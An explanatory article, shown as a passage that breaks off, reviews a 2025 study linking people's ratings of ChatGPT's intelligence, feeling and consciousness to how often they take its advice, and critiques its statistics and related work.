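# Whether people take advice from an AI they see as intelligent or as conscious: the study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025)

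## Why might seeing a mind in a chatbot change whether people trust it?

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. Many people think it has something like a mind. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked whether those people also take more of its advice. Among 410 US adults, those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often to answers labelled as ChatGPT's. Those who rated it as more conscious did not, and those who rated it as more capable of feeling switched slightly less often.

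Clara Colombatto is a psychologist, Jonathan Birch a philosopher and Stephen Fleming a neuroscientist, and their question draws on all three fields. Each of the words "mind", "conscious" and "trust" has more than one meaning in that question.

### Two dimensions of mind

Mental state attribution means judging, rightly or wrongly, that something has a mental capacity, such as memory or fear. Someone who thinks a passenger is annoyed by a missed turn is attributing a mental state, as is someone who thinks the satnav is annoyed.

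In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested the long-held assumption that people judge minds along a single scale, from no mind to a full one. Their online survey used 13 characters, including a five-month-old infant, an adult woman, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, a respondent compared the characters two at a time on one capacity, judging, for example, whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to work out which of 18 capacities rose and fell together across the characters.

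The capacities fell into two groups. Gray and colleagues called one "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. They called the other "agency", which covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, call a corresponding pair "emotion" and "intelligence", while Colombatto and colleagues use "experience" and "intelligence".

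A baby feels hunger and fear but cannot plan, so it has a lot of experience and little intelligence. An adult has a lot of both, and respondents in 2007 rated adults that way. They rated God high in agency and low in experience. They gave the robot moderate agency and low experience, according to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*. The gap may seem even wider for an LLM, because it writes fluent, apparently reasoned text but gives people little reason to think it feels anything.

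The two dimensions were also linked to different moral reactions. Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) and only weakly with experience (0.22). Answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). If blame and sympathy depend on different parts of a perceived mind, trust might also depend on one part and not the other.

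Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate some 40 entities, from a rock to the United Nations to themselves, and found in four studies that one dimension was enough, explaining roughly 80% to 85% of the variation. The 2007 data were similar in that experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found three components, called body, heart and mind. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three, but drew the boundaries between them differently.

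Weisman and colleagues argue that the 2007 method, which compares characters with one another, reveals how people sort beings but may reveal little about how they divide up mental life. To study that, they say, researchers should ask people to rate a single being on many capacities. Colombatto and Fleming did roughly this with ChatGPT in an earlier survey, and the ratings separated into experience and intelligence. The two-way split is therefore better supported as a description of how Americans rate ChatGPT than as a general theory of how people perceive minds.

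### Consciousness as a question of its own

Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. It differs from the dimension called "Experience", which groups particular feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt, because it concerns whether the system has any inner life at all. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes a definition from recent work on AI which states that a conscious being need not be highly intelligent. The same passage leaves open whether conscious "pure thought" could exist without anything sensory. If it could, a system might be conscious without feeling joy or fear.

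Survey respondents also don't consistently group "consciousness" with one set of mental capacities. Gray and colleagues listed it under experience, but Malle points out that it belonged almost equally to both of their dimensions, and he left it out of his own list of capacities. In the studies by Weisman and colleagues, "being conscious" grouped with bodily states such as hunger and pain. Because its grouping is so inconsistent, the item is a poor substitute for a measure of either dimension.

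Whether people see a system as conscious is a separate question from whether it is conscious. The 2026 paper *AI models as consciousness attributors* calls these the attributional and the ontological question, and notes that the cues that influence people aren't necessarily related to what would make a system conscious. It cites an earlier survey on LLM dialogue in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make people see consciousness. The same cue could make some respondents see more consciousness and others less. Colombatto and colleagues studied only attribution, so their results don't depend on whether ChatGPT is conscious.

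### The 2024 survey behind the measures

The rating scales in the 2025 study come from a survey that Colombatto and Fleming published a year earlier in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*. They surveyed 300 US adults in July 2023. McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, describes the sample as roughly matching the country in age and gender. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). They also rated it on many other mental states, such as hunger, shame, planning and memory, and reported how often they used it.

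Of the participants, 33% gave ChatGPT no consciousness at all. The other 67% gave it some possibility of consciousness, and news coverage focused on this figure. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reported that most people say yes, and Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* made much the same claim. Both overstate the result, because the 67% includes everyone who chose a rating above the bottom of the scale, even by a single point, and the average rating was about 26 out of 100.

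A rating of 20 is also hard to interpret. Someone who gives it could think that ChatGPT is probably not conscious, or that it is slightly conscious. Live Science explains the scale as a measure of confidence, whereas Colombatto, speaking to McKenzie, talked of people who attribute "a little bit of consciousness". The 2025 study uses the same scale, so its ratings are ambiguous in the same way.

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a similar result from Poland. In a later survey of 1,736 people there, which also used a scale from 1 to 100, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT.

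People who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. In the lecture slides *Perceiving Minds* (2024), Colombatto reports that 57% of the sample had used ChatGPT at least once, and that each step up in frequency (from monthly to twice a month, say) was associated with a consciousness rating about five points higher. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought regular users would come to see it as a tool. Colombatto told McKenzie that the direction of the link was unknown, since use may lead people to see consciousness, or people who already see it may use the chatbot more. Colombatto and colleagues cite a finding by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone that reading as few as three answers from ChatGPT led people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. This gives some support to the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

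According to the slides, people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to see more feelings in it (consciousness ratings correlated at 0.65 with the experience dimension), but their consciousness ratings were almost unrelated to how intelligent they thought it was (0.03). So if trust depends on perceived intelligence, we have no strong reason to expect people who see consciousness in a chatbot to trust it more.

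For the 2025 study, the researchers kept the consciousness question unchanged and used 20 of the other mental states, ten for each dimension.

### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

"I trust ChatGPT" can describe an attitude or a habit, and a person can have one without the other. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a sequence that psychologists borrowed from research on trust between people. Someone forms an impression of how trustworthy a system is, and this influences their attitude, which is their willingness to rely on the system. The attitude may then lead to behaviour, such as revising a judgement after the system recommends something else.

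How much people say they trust an AI system often differs from how much they rely on it. Some people report trusting a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Others report less trust but still take the advice. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Researchers can measure reported trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe what people do to measure reliance, which is why Colombatto and colleagues built their study around a task in which participants received advice.

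Neither measure shows whether the reliance is warranted, because that depends on how good the system is. People can make the mistake of accepting every answer from a system that is right half the time, or of ignoring one that is nearly always right. Everett and colleagues argue for calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves.

In their review, Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the belief that an AI system does its job, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and well-intentioned. Perceived intelligence bears most obviously on performance trust, while perceived feeling could plausibly affect moral trust, since something that feels might also care. Some philosophers hold that real trust requires a partner with motives such as good will, so people can rely on a machine only as they rely on a chair. A user who sees a mind in a chatbot may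 nonetheless believe it can be trusted in this fuller sense.

Which consideration matters more seems to depend on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, in which performance predicted trust in every category of AI but mattered relatively more for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. That evidence left open whether people would be more likely to take a chatbot's advice if they thought it had feelings.

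### What studies of human-like machines left open

Most earlier evidence came from work on anthropomorphism, which means treating or describing something non-human as if it had human qualities. Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported in 2014 that anthropomorphism increased trust in an autonomous vehicle. Colombatto and colleagues group that result with other studies in which people trusted cars more when they had human features such as a name, a gender or a voice, even though these features had nothing to do with how well the cars drove. Other researchers had linked anthropomorphism to trust in robots doing arithmetic and in chatbots on shopping sites. There was also evidence that people's trust in human-like agents falls less after the agents make mistakes.

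In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States interact with a simulated LLM. It answered either in text alone or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made people anthropomorphise the LLM more and rate its information as more accurate. Using "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one context.

Ratings of accuracy are opinions, however, and opinions may be easier to change than behaviour. According to Colombatto and colleagues' summary, Kulms and Kopp (2019) found that human-likeness affected self-reported trust more than trusting behaviour, which depended more on how accurate the advice was.

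A further difficulty remains even where behaviour does change. A car with a name and a calm voice may seem more competent, and it may also seem more capable of feeling. Suppose each perception has its own weight in trust:

change in trust = *a* × (change in perceived intelligence) + *b* × (change in perceived experience)

An experimenter who adds a voice and measures only trust cannot tell how much of the change came from perceived intelligence and how much from perceived experience. Say the voice raises both perceptions by 10 points and trust by 3 (the numbers are invented). Perceived intelligence may account for the whole increase, with *a* at 0.3 and *b* at zero, or perceived experience may, with *a* at zero and *b* at 0.3. Or *a* could be 0.5 and *b* −0.2, in which case seeing the car as able to feel lowers trust, and the voice helps only because it makes the car seem more intelligent.

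Researchers had already distinguished perceived conscious experience from perceived agency. The 2023 paper *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, for example, treats them as separate influences on whether people regain trust in a robot. But it was unclear how much each mattered, relative to the other, for advice from an LLM. Colombatto and colleagues gave their chatbot no voice or face, told everyone that the advice came from ChatGPT, and had each person rate its intelligence, capacity for feeling and consciousness separately.

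## How was the study run, and what did it find?

### One trial of the advice task

A participant might see the question "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" Suppose she picks Colombia. The next screen shows her answer alongside "ChatGPT's choice: Germany", and she presses "y" to change her answer or "n" to keep it. Each participant answered 40 questions like this, some of which asked for the country with the smaller population. About one trial in ten was followed by a catch question about which country ChatGPT had just chosen.

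The advice presented as ChatGPT's actually came from ten people who had done the same quiz earlier, comparing pairs drawn from 53 countries with populations between 25 million and 500 million. Colombatto and colleagues showed each participant 40 answers from one of these people, which let the researchers control the accuracy and format of the advice. Participants did not converse with an LLM. They saw only the name of a country, with no explanation or friendly tone, so the results concern how people treat a bare answer that they believe came from ChatGPT.

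Such a belief can affect people's judgments by itself. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) showed people recorded answers to the same kind of population quiz, labelling some as another person's and some as a computer algorithm's. Humans had given all the answers, but observers judged the "algorithm" slightly more confident (63 against 59 out of 100).

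The advice in the 2025 study was right 62.48% of the time. The real ChatGPT would probably have done better on the populations of large countries, so a participant who deferred to the advice was not necessarily being gullible.

### The ratings and the sample

In the other task, participants answered the consciousness question and then rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of the 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The intelligence items included deciding and knowing, and the experience items included hope and resentment. The order of the two tasks was random. In the final sample, 209 people did the advice task first and 201 did the ratings first.

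Participants first read a short introduction that mentioned ChatGPT's "detailed and articulate responses" and its more than 100 million users. This may have raised their opinion of ChatGPT, but they all read the same text, so it cannot explain why some rated ChatGPT higher than others did.

The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, in July and August 2024, and matched the sample to the census by age and gender. They had planned for 200 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. The results from the first 200 were inconclusive about consciousness, so the team preregistered a plan to add people in batches of 50 until the evidence passed a set threshold in either direction or the total reached 500. The evidence never passed the threshold, so they stopped at 500.

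They then excluded 90 people, leaving 410 with an average age of 47. Seven had reported problems, one had given answers that made no sense, and 82 had got fewer than 70% of the catch questions right. Each of the 40 trials had a one-in-ten chance of including a catch question, so a typical participant saw about four. The 70% rule was strict, since anyone who saw three or fewer failed it with a single mistake. Because the questions were about ChatGPT's choices, the rule may have removed some of the people who paid least attention to the advice.

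Extending a study after seeing its results makes its p-values harder to trust. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no real relationship exists. Researchers who find nothing decisive and then recruit more people are more likely to get a small p-value by chance. *Informed Bayesian survival analysis* explains that with continuous checking, the probability of rejecting a true "no effect" hypothesis approaches certainty. Colombatto and colleagues checked far less often and fixed their stopping rule before extending the sample, but their p-values are still weaker evidence than they would be in a study of fixed size.

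For this reason, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming also reported Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and a value near 1 gives little evidence for either. In *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020) consider it legitimate to collect data until the Bayes factor reaches a target or the sample reaches a maximum, as was done here. Not all statisticians think this fully solves the problem. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* warns that good results in simulations of one common test may not carry over to other kinds of model.

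### How often people switched

Before seeing any advice, participants got 62.70% of the questions right. The advice conflicted with their answer on 38.57% of trials, or about 15 of the 40. They switched on 58.30% of those, or about nine times each. In this study, "advice-taking" means the percentage of conflicting trials on which a person switched.

Switching did not make people more accurate. Their final score was 63.08%, and the Bayes factor favoured no change by about 12 to 1. This result was very likely because the task had only two options and the advisers were as accurate as the participants. When they disagreed, exactly one of them was right, so the advice must have been right about half the time. Someone who always switched would have scored about the same as someone who never did. The task therefore measures how willing people are to defer, but not whether they defer wisely or too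 much.

Participants had little chance to learn how good the advice was, because they received feedback only on the catch questions. They switched answers in 56.90% of conflicts in the first 20 trials and 59.63% in the last 20, and people who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more likely to follow it.

The 58% switching rate is specific to this set-up. Colombatto and Fleming used the same keep-or-change prompt in a visual task, with advice from "another participant" or "a computer algorithm". When that advice conflicted with their answer, people switched only about 30% of the time. People may have switched more here because they expected ChatGPT to know facts like populations.

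On average, participants rated ChatGPT at 59.39 for intelligence and 12.25 for experience. The average consciousness rating was 21.51, but a minority of high ratings raised it, and half the participants gave a rating of 6 or lower. About 57% allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, compared with 67% in the 2024 survey.

### Consciousness and advice-taking

The correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking was −0.10. People who rated the AI as more conscious tended to switch very slightly less, and the ratings account for about 1% of the variation in switching. The p-value was 0.043, which would barely count as significant in a study with a fixed sample size.

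Colombatto and colleagues ran two Bayesian tests on this correlation. The first compared "no correlation" with "a correlation in either direction" and gave a Bayes factor of 0.47, so the data fit "no correlation" about twice as well. This is weak evidence by the rule of thumb in van Doorn and colleagues, which treats a ratio between 1 and 3 as weak, between 3 and 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong. The second compared "no correlation" with "a positive correlation" and gave a Bayes factor of 0.02, so the data fit "no correlation" about 50 times better. This is strong evidence against the idea that people who see consciousness in ChatGPT take more of its advice.

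It is not strong evidence that the two are unrelated. The two-directional hypothesis gives equal weight to positive and negative correlations, so its Bayes factor is the average of the factors for each direction:

0.47 ≈ (0.02 + *x*) / 2

Here *x* is the Bayes factor for a negative correlation against none. It is about 0.92, calculated from the published results since the paper does not report it. A value this close to 1 means the data barely favor either possibility over the other.

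The result also depends on what correlations each hypothesis predicts. The default test treats a correlation of −0.9 as no less likely in advance than one of −0.1, though few psychologists would expect anything near −0.9 here. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015), in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, show that researchers can change this assumption to test a different hypothesis on the same data. A test that treated small correlations as more likely than large ones would probably have favoured a small negative link a little more, and would have counted less heavily against a tiny positive one.

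Further checks were inconclusive. Among people who rated consciousness above the minimum, the correlation was −0.14, with a Bayes factor of 0.90. A rank-based correlation, which limits the influence of extreme ratings, was −0.07 for the whole sample.

The authors suggest that consciousness ratings may combine judgments of experience and intelligence, which are related to switching in opposite directions and so could largely cancel out. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to rate it higher on experience and, less strongly, on intelligence.

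### Intelligence, experience and the size of the links

To separate the two dimensions, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates how switching varies with each rating while taking account of the other. With switching in percentage points and ratings on the 100-point scale, the published coefficients give:

switching = constant + 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × (intelligence × experience)

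The intelligence coefficient is almost four standard errors from zero (SE = 0.08), and the experience coefficient is about two (SE = 0.51). The interaction term, which allows the link between advice-taking and one rating to depend on the level of the other, was not statistically significant (p = 0.171).

The study found a negative relation between experience and advice-taking, so it is wrong to summarise it as finding no relation. The p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence, particularly since the sample was extended, but the Bayesian analysis gave firmer support. Models that included experience did about 108 times better than models that left it out, and models that included intelligence did about 635 times better than models without it.

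Colombatto and colleagues describe advice-taking as "strongly" related to intelligence. The evidence for the link is strong, but the link itself is modest. For someone who rates the AI's experience at zero, rating its intelligence 10 points higher goes with about 3 percentage points more switching. A difference of one standard deviation (25 points, the typical distance of a rating from the average) goes with about 8 percentage points more, or roughly one extra switch over 15 conflicts. Participants differed far more than that for other reasons, since the standard deviation of advice-taking was about 37 percentage points in the first half of the task alone.

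*Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* explains that when a model contains an interaction, each variable's coefficient describes its link to the outcome only when the other variable is zero. It is therefore misleading to compare the sizes of the two coefficients here, 1.04 and 0.31, and conclude that experience matters more than three times as much as intelligence. Unless the researchers shifted the ratings so that zero meant "average", which the study's paper does not mention, −1.04 is the experience slope for someone who gives ChatGPT no intelligence at all, and hardly anyone in the sample came close to that.

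The slope at the average intelligence rating is more informative, and the published figures allow a rough calculation:

−1.04 + 0.01 × 59.39 ≈ −0.45

Among people who rated ChatGPT about as intelligent as most participants did, an experience rating 10 points higher goes with roughly 4 or 5 percentage points less switching. This estimate is imprecise because the paper rounds the interaction coefficient to 0.01. The other statistics reported for that term suggest that the experience slope could be anywhere from about −0.43 to −0.63, before allowing for sampling error. A similar calculation raises the intelligence slope to about 0.43 at the average experience rating, so the two slopes are broadly similar in size but opposite in direction.

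The authors also ran an analysis they label exploratory, which modelled each decision to switch or stay instead of each person's overall rate. It found effects in the same directions, with coefficients of 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience. These are on a different scale from the percentages above, so their resemblance to the slopes just calculated is a coincidence.

The precision of that model is harder to accept. Its standard errors are 0.04 and 0.05, whereas the matching model for consciousness, fitted to the same people's decisions, has a standard error of 0.50. Differences in how the researchers scaled the ratings may explain part of the gap. The model may also have treated some 6,300 decisions as independent, although they came from 410 people with stable habits, which would make the estimates look more certain than they are. The researchers have posted their data and code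 on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so others can check. Until someone does, the regression on each person's overall rate is the safer basis for judging how certain the links are.

### Reported trust and use of other AI

At the end of the study, participants said how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the country questions and in general. Those who reported more trust tended to take its advice more, with correlations of 0.58 for trust on the country questions and 0.41 for general trust.

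People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to report higher general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25, with a Bayes factor above 40,000), but they did not follow that advice more. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may say they trust an adviser but act more cautiously, especially when the adviser is unfamiliar or non-human.

Part of the gap may arise because the general question covers every kind of advice, and someone may trust ChatGPT on a personal problem without thinking it knows the population of Colombia. The correlation between consciousness ratings and trust on the country task was only 0.11, and the Bayes factor of 0.83 is inconclusive about whether any link exists. A tendency to choose high numbers on any rating scale would also create a positive correlation between two ratings, but not between a rating and a count of key presses.

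The researchers also asked how often people used digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and social AI (companionship chatbots such as Replika). The table shows the change in each measure associated with a one-step increase in how often people used each kind of AI, such as from "about once a week" to "about once a day", holding use of the other two constant.

| Kind of AI | Consciousness rating (points) | Advice-taking (percentage points) |
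|---|---|---|
| Social AI | +4.50 | −2.33 |
| Digital assistants | −0.02 (not significant) | +2.98 |
| General chatbots | +0.30 (not significant) | +0.65 (not significant) |

People who used social AI more often saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and took less of its advice. How often people used general chatbots predicted neither. In the 2024 survey, however, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2024 survey covered only ChatGPT, and some frequent ChatGPT users may have used companion chatbots too.

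These usage analyses were exploratory, and the social AI results depend on a minority of participants, since more than half had never used such an app. The evidence that social AI use is linked to attributing consciousness to AI is still extremely strong (a Bayes factor of about 10 billion), but the evidence for a link with advice-taking is only moderate (about 5). Companion apps may encourage people to see minds in other chatbots, or people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to seek out these apps.

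## Do these beliefs cause people to follow the advice, and do other studies agree?

Colombatto and colleagues suggest why people might be more likely to follow an AI system's advice if they see it as intelligent, but less likely if they think it has feelings. Users may treat knowledge and memory as signs that a system is accurate. They may also expect a system with emotions to be volatile, biased or unpredictable, and therefore a poor source of facts. The study tested neither explanation, because the researchers did not ask participants whether ChatGPT seemed accurate, volatile or biased.

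Both explanations assume that people's beliefs affect what they do. In their conclusion, the researchers write that attributions of intelligence "enhanced trust" and that attributions of experience "tended to reduce trust". Some later work repeats this causal wording. For example, *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) cites recent work as suggesting that seeing intelligence in an LLM can make people more willing to accept its advice. But Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs that participants already held rather than changing them, and people with different beliefs may differ in many other ways.

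### Could taking the advice have changed the ratings?

About half of the participants did the advice task before they rated ChatGPT. Someone who had just accepted nine of its answers might conclude that it must be intelligent. That belief would then be a result of taking the advice rather than the cause.

The researchers checked whether the order of the tasks affected the ratings. People who did the advice task first rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 60.28 on average, compared with 58.46 among those who did the ratings first. For experience, the averages were 13.55 and 10.89. The Bayes factors favour no difference, by about 7 to 1 for intelligence and a little over 3 to 1 for experience. Consciousness ratings differed more (24.18 after the advice task, 18.71 before it), but the Bayes factor of 0.76 is inconclusive.

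The task therefore barely changed the average ratings of intelligence and experience. It could still have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Suppose everyone starts with the same opinion of ChatGPT. Half of them follow most of its advice and then rate it 10 points higher, while the other half ignore the advice and rate it 10 points lower. The average stays the same, but people who took more advice now give higher ratings, a correlation created entirely by the task.

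Some people rated ChatGPT before doing the task, so the task could not have affected their ratings. If the link between ratings and following advice is as strong among them as among the rest, the task did not produce it. The paper reports the link only for both groups together, but anyone could compare the groups using the public data. Even if the link is strong among those who gave their ratings first, some of them might have followed ChatGPT's advice just to be consistent with having rated it as intelligent.

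### Could something else explain both?

Someone who thinks well of AI in general may rate ChatGPT as intelligent and also take its advice, without the first causing the second. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that such opinions tend to occur together. Among 1,530 US adults, those aged 18 to 26 saw a simulated LLM as less competent, less conscious and less human-like than older people did, trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. Age could therefore produce a correlation between perceived intelligence and trust, and the regressions in the 2025 paper do not adjust for age.

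People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling took slightly less. A generally good opinion of AI would explain the first result but fits the second badly, because it should have led people both to credit ChatGPT with more feeling and to take more of its advice.

However, the regression itself could have produced that negative link. If some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale, that habit might raise their intelligence and experience ratings equally, while only a real belief in ChatGPT's intelligence makes people switch. The regression would then use the experience rating to subtract the habit from the intelligence rating, which would give experience a negative coefficient even if nobody distrusted a machine with feelings. The habit does not explain why people who gave higher consciousness ratings switched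 slightly less before this adjustment, but that correlation was very weak.

People's confidence in their own answers is another possible cause. Those who feel unsure about geography have good reason to switch answers, and they may also be more impressed by a system that seems to know it. The researchers recorded whether people's first answers were right, but did not ask how sure they were.

### A second study of factual advice

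*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. In August 2025, the researchers gave 604 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer and an explanation of roughly 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious LLM. Half of the answers were wrong, and half of the explanations were self-contradictory. Participants also rated LLMs on ten mental capacities, using seven-point scales.

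In an exploratory analysis, people who gave higher "cognitive" ratings, for capacities such as reasoning and remembering, agreed with Theta more often (log-odds coefficient 0.163, SE 0.063, p = 0.010). At the overall agreement rate of about 76%, a rating one point higher corresponds to roughly 3 percentage points more agreement.

The link in the 2025 study is of a similar size. A difference of a sixth of its scale, roughly equivalent to one point on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 5 percentage points more switching. Because the advice conflicted with people's answers on only 39% of trials, this comes to about 2 percentage points more agreement over the whole task.

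"Emotional" ratings did not predict agreement (p = 0.224). The intelligence result has therefore reappeared with different questions and much longer answers, but the negative link between experience ratings and advice-taking has not. This is a weak test of that link, though, because the five "emotional" items were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is a feeling. Self-awareness is arguably closer to consciousness, which also did not predict more advice-taking in the 2025 study.

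Agreement is also a looser measure than switching, because participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own, and some who agreed would have chosen the same answer anyway. They agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), perhaps because the questions were easy to get wrong.

### Changing beliefs with a video

Chen and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs by randomly assigning them to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In an earlier study of 470 people, the companion video had raised average cognitive ratings to 5.00, compared with 4.47 among everyone else, and average emotional ratings to 2.15, compared with 1.62. The companion video raised ratings again in the 2025 sample.

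Seeing the companion video made almost no difference to how often people agreed with Theta. Those who saw it agreed 76.58% of the time, compared with 75.83% for those who saw no video, and the differences among the four groups were not significant (p = 0.487). This result could be read as evidence that perceived intelligence has no effect on reliance.

However, the video changed beliefs so little that even a real effect would have been hard to see. Suppose the link between cognitive ratings and agreement is entirely causal. The expected effect is the rise in the rating, times the coefficient, times a factor that converts log-odds into a proportion near 76% agreement:

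0.53 × 0.163 × (0.76 × 0.24) ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6 percentage points, too small an effect for the experiment to have detected reliably. Each group contained about 150 people answering eight questions, and the margin of error on each group's agreement rate was around 5 points either way. The null result therefore does not rule out a causal link. The video also raised emotional ratings, and if seeing feelings in an LLM makes people rely on it less, the two effects would partly cancel out.

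Other results suggest that messages can change trust or reliance without making an LLM seem more intelligent. In the earlier study, people who saw the tool video reported more trust in LLM outputs than those who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7), although they attributed fewer mental capacities to LLMs. The machine video had little effect on those attributions, but people who saw it in the later study agreed with fewer self-contradictory answers (57%, compared with 62% across all groups).

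Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that using an AI system changes beliefs about it. They randomized the task order. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already answered questions with Theta's help gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar in the tool video group (4.79 against 5.33). This evidence is modest, since there was no reliable drop across the three video groups combined. Theta's contradictions were easy to see, whereas a country name alone gave participants in the 2025 study little reason to revise their opinion.

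### Warmer messages

Mizrak and colleagues did change how often people followed advice. In their study, 462 working adults compared the populations of six pairs of countries, again including Germany and Colombia. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country. Half of the participants got this recommendation in a neutral message that recorded their choice and restated the criterion. The other half got a warmer message, which began "I can see why you may have chosen [their country]" and called their judgment understandable.

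| | Neutral message | Warmer message |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 26.3% | 39.4% |

The warmer message increased switching in both cases. Because the AI always disagreed with the participant, its advice was wrong whenever the participant had been right, which was 64% of the time. The extra switching therefore changed about five answers in every hundred from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right.

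Participants were assigned to the messages at random, so the messages caused the difference, but it is harder to tell which features of the messages mattered. The warmer version took the person's perspective, praised their judgment, tailored the wording to their choice and was slightly longer. Any of these could have made people more willing to switch. For instance, being told that a mistake is understandable may make it less embarrassing to correct.

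The experiment also does not show what happens when people think an AI can feel. Participants who saw the warmer message rated the AI as more socially intelligent (3.46 against 2.89 out of 5), but the scale measured whether it seemed able to understand their perspective or anticipate their reactions, which is closer to intelligence than to experience. The researchers did not ask participants whether the AI could feel happiness or fear, and they measured perceptions only after all six decisions. The result shows that social cues can increase advice-taking, but perceived feeling could still increase it, reduce it or have no effect.

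The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through their own LinkedIn contacts and emails to company employees. Random assignment keeps the comparison between messages fair, but people who volunteer for a professional contact may be unusually cooperative, so the size of the effect could differ in other groups.

### Personal, moral and emotional advice

An adviser doesn't need feelings to know the size of a population. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that perceived emotion may matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health, perhaps even more than intelligence. For example, someone going through a divorce may want an adviser who knows what loss is like.

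People do act on advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. Neither finding shows whether thinking an AI can feel makes people more or less likely to follow its advice.

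*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reports the nearest test. In it, 193 Korean students had a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. In one version, Cure gave only factual information about problems such as academic stress. In another, it recounted a painful experience someone else had described to it. In the third, it presented the experience as its own and spoke of its negative feelings. A separate sample of 41 adults rated Cure's capacity for experience higher in each successive version, at 3.24, 3.78 and 4.34 out of 7.

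The effect of disclosure on trust depended on how Cure looked. When Cure was pictured as a woman, in a photograph, average trust rose from 3.19 with no disclosure to 4.26 with the deepest disclosure. When it was pictured as a faceless machine, average trust was 4.12 with no disclosure, 4.37 with the milder disclosure and 3.60 with the deepest, but no two of these averages differed significantly. The contrast between the two appearances was clearer and remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

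If the result holds, an AI that seems to have feelings does not always affect trust in the same way. Jang and colleagues propose that people find it unsettling when an obvious machine claims an inner life. They draw on earlier experiments in which a computer described as able to feel hunger and fear unnerved people more than one described as able only to plan and act. Unease about ChatGPT having feelings could also explain the negative link in the 2025 study, even if people did not think it was biased or volatile.

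Jang and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they dropped 21 suspicious responses from the group that saw the machine picture and the milder disclosure, where trust in the machine-like counsellor was highest. They measured trust in Cure's competence as a counsellor, not whether students followed its advice. Every version had a picture, so the results cannot show which pattern would hold for a text-only chatbot.

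Other recent studies cover only part of the question:

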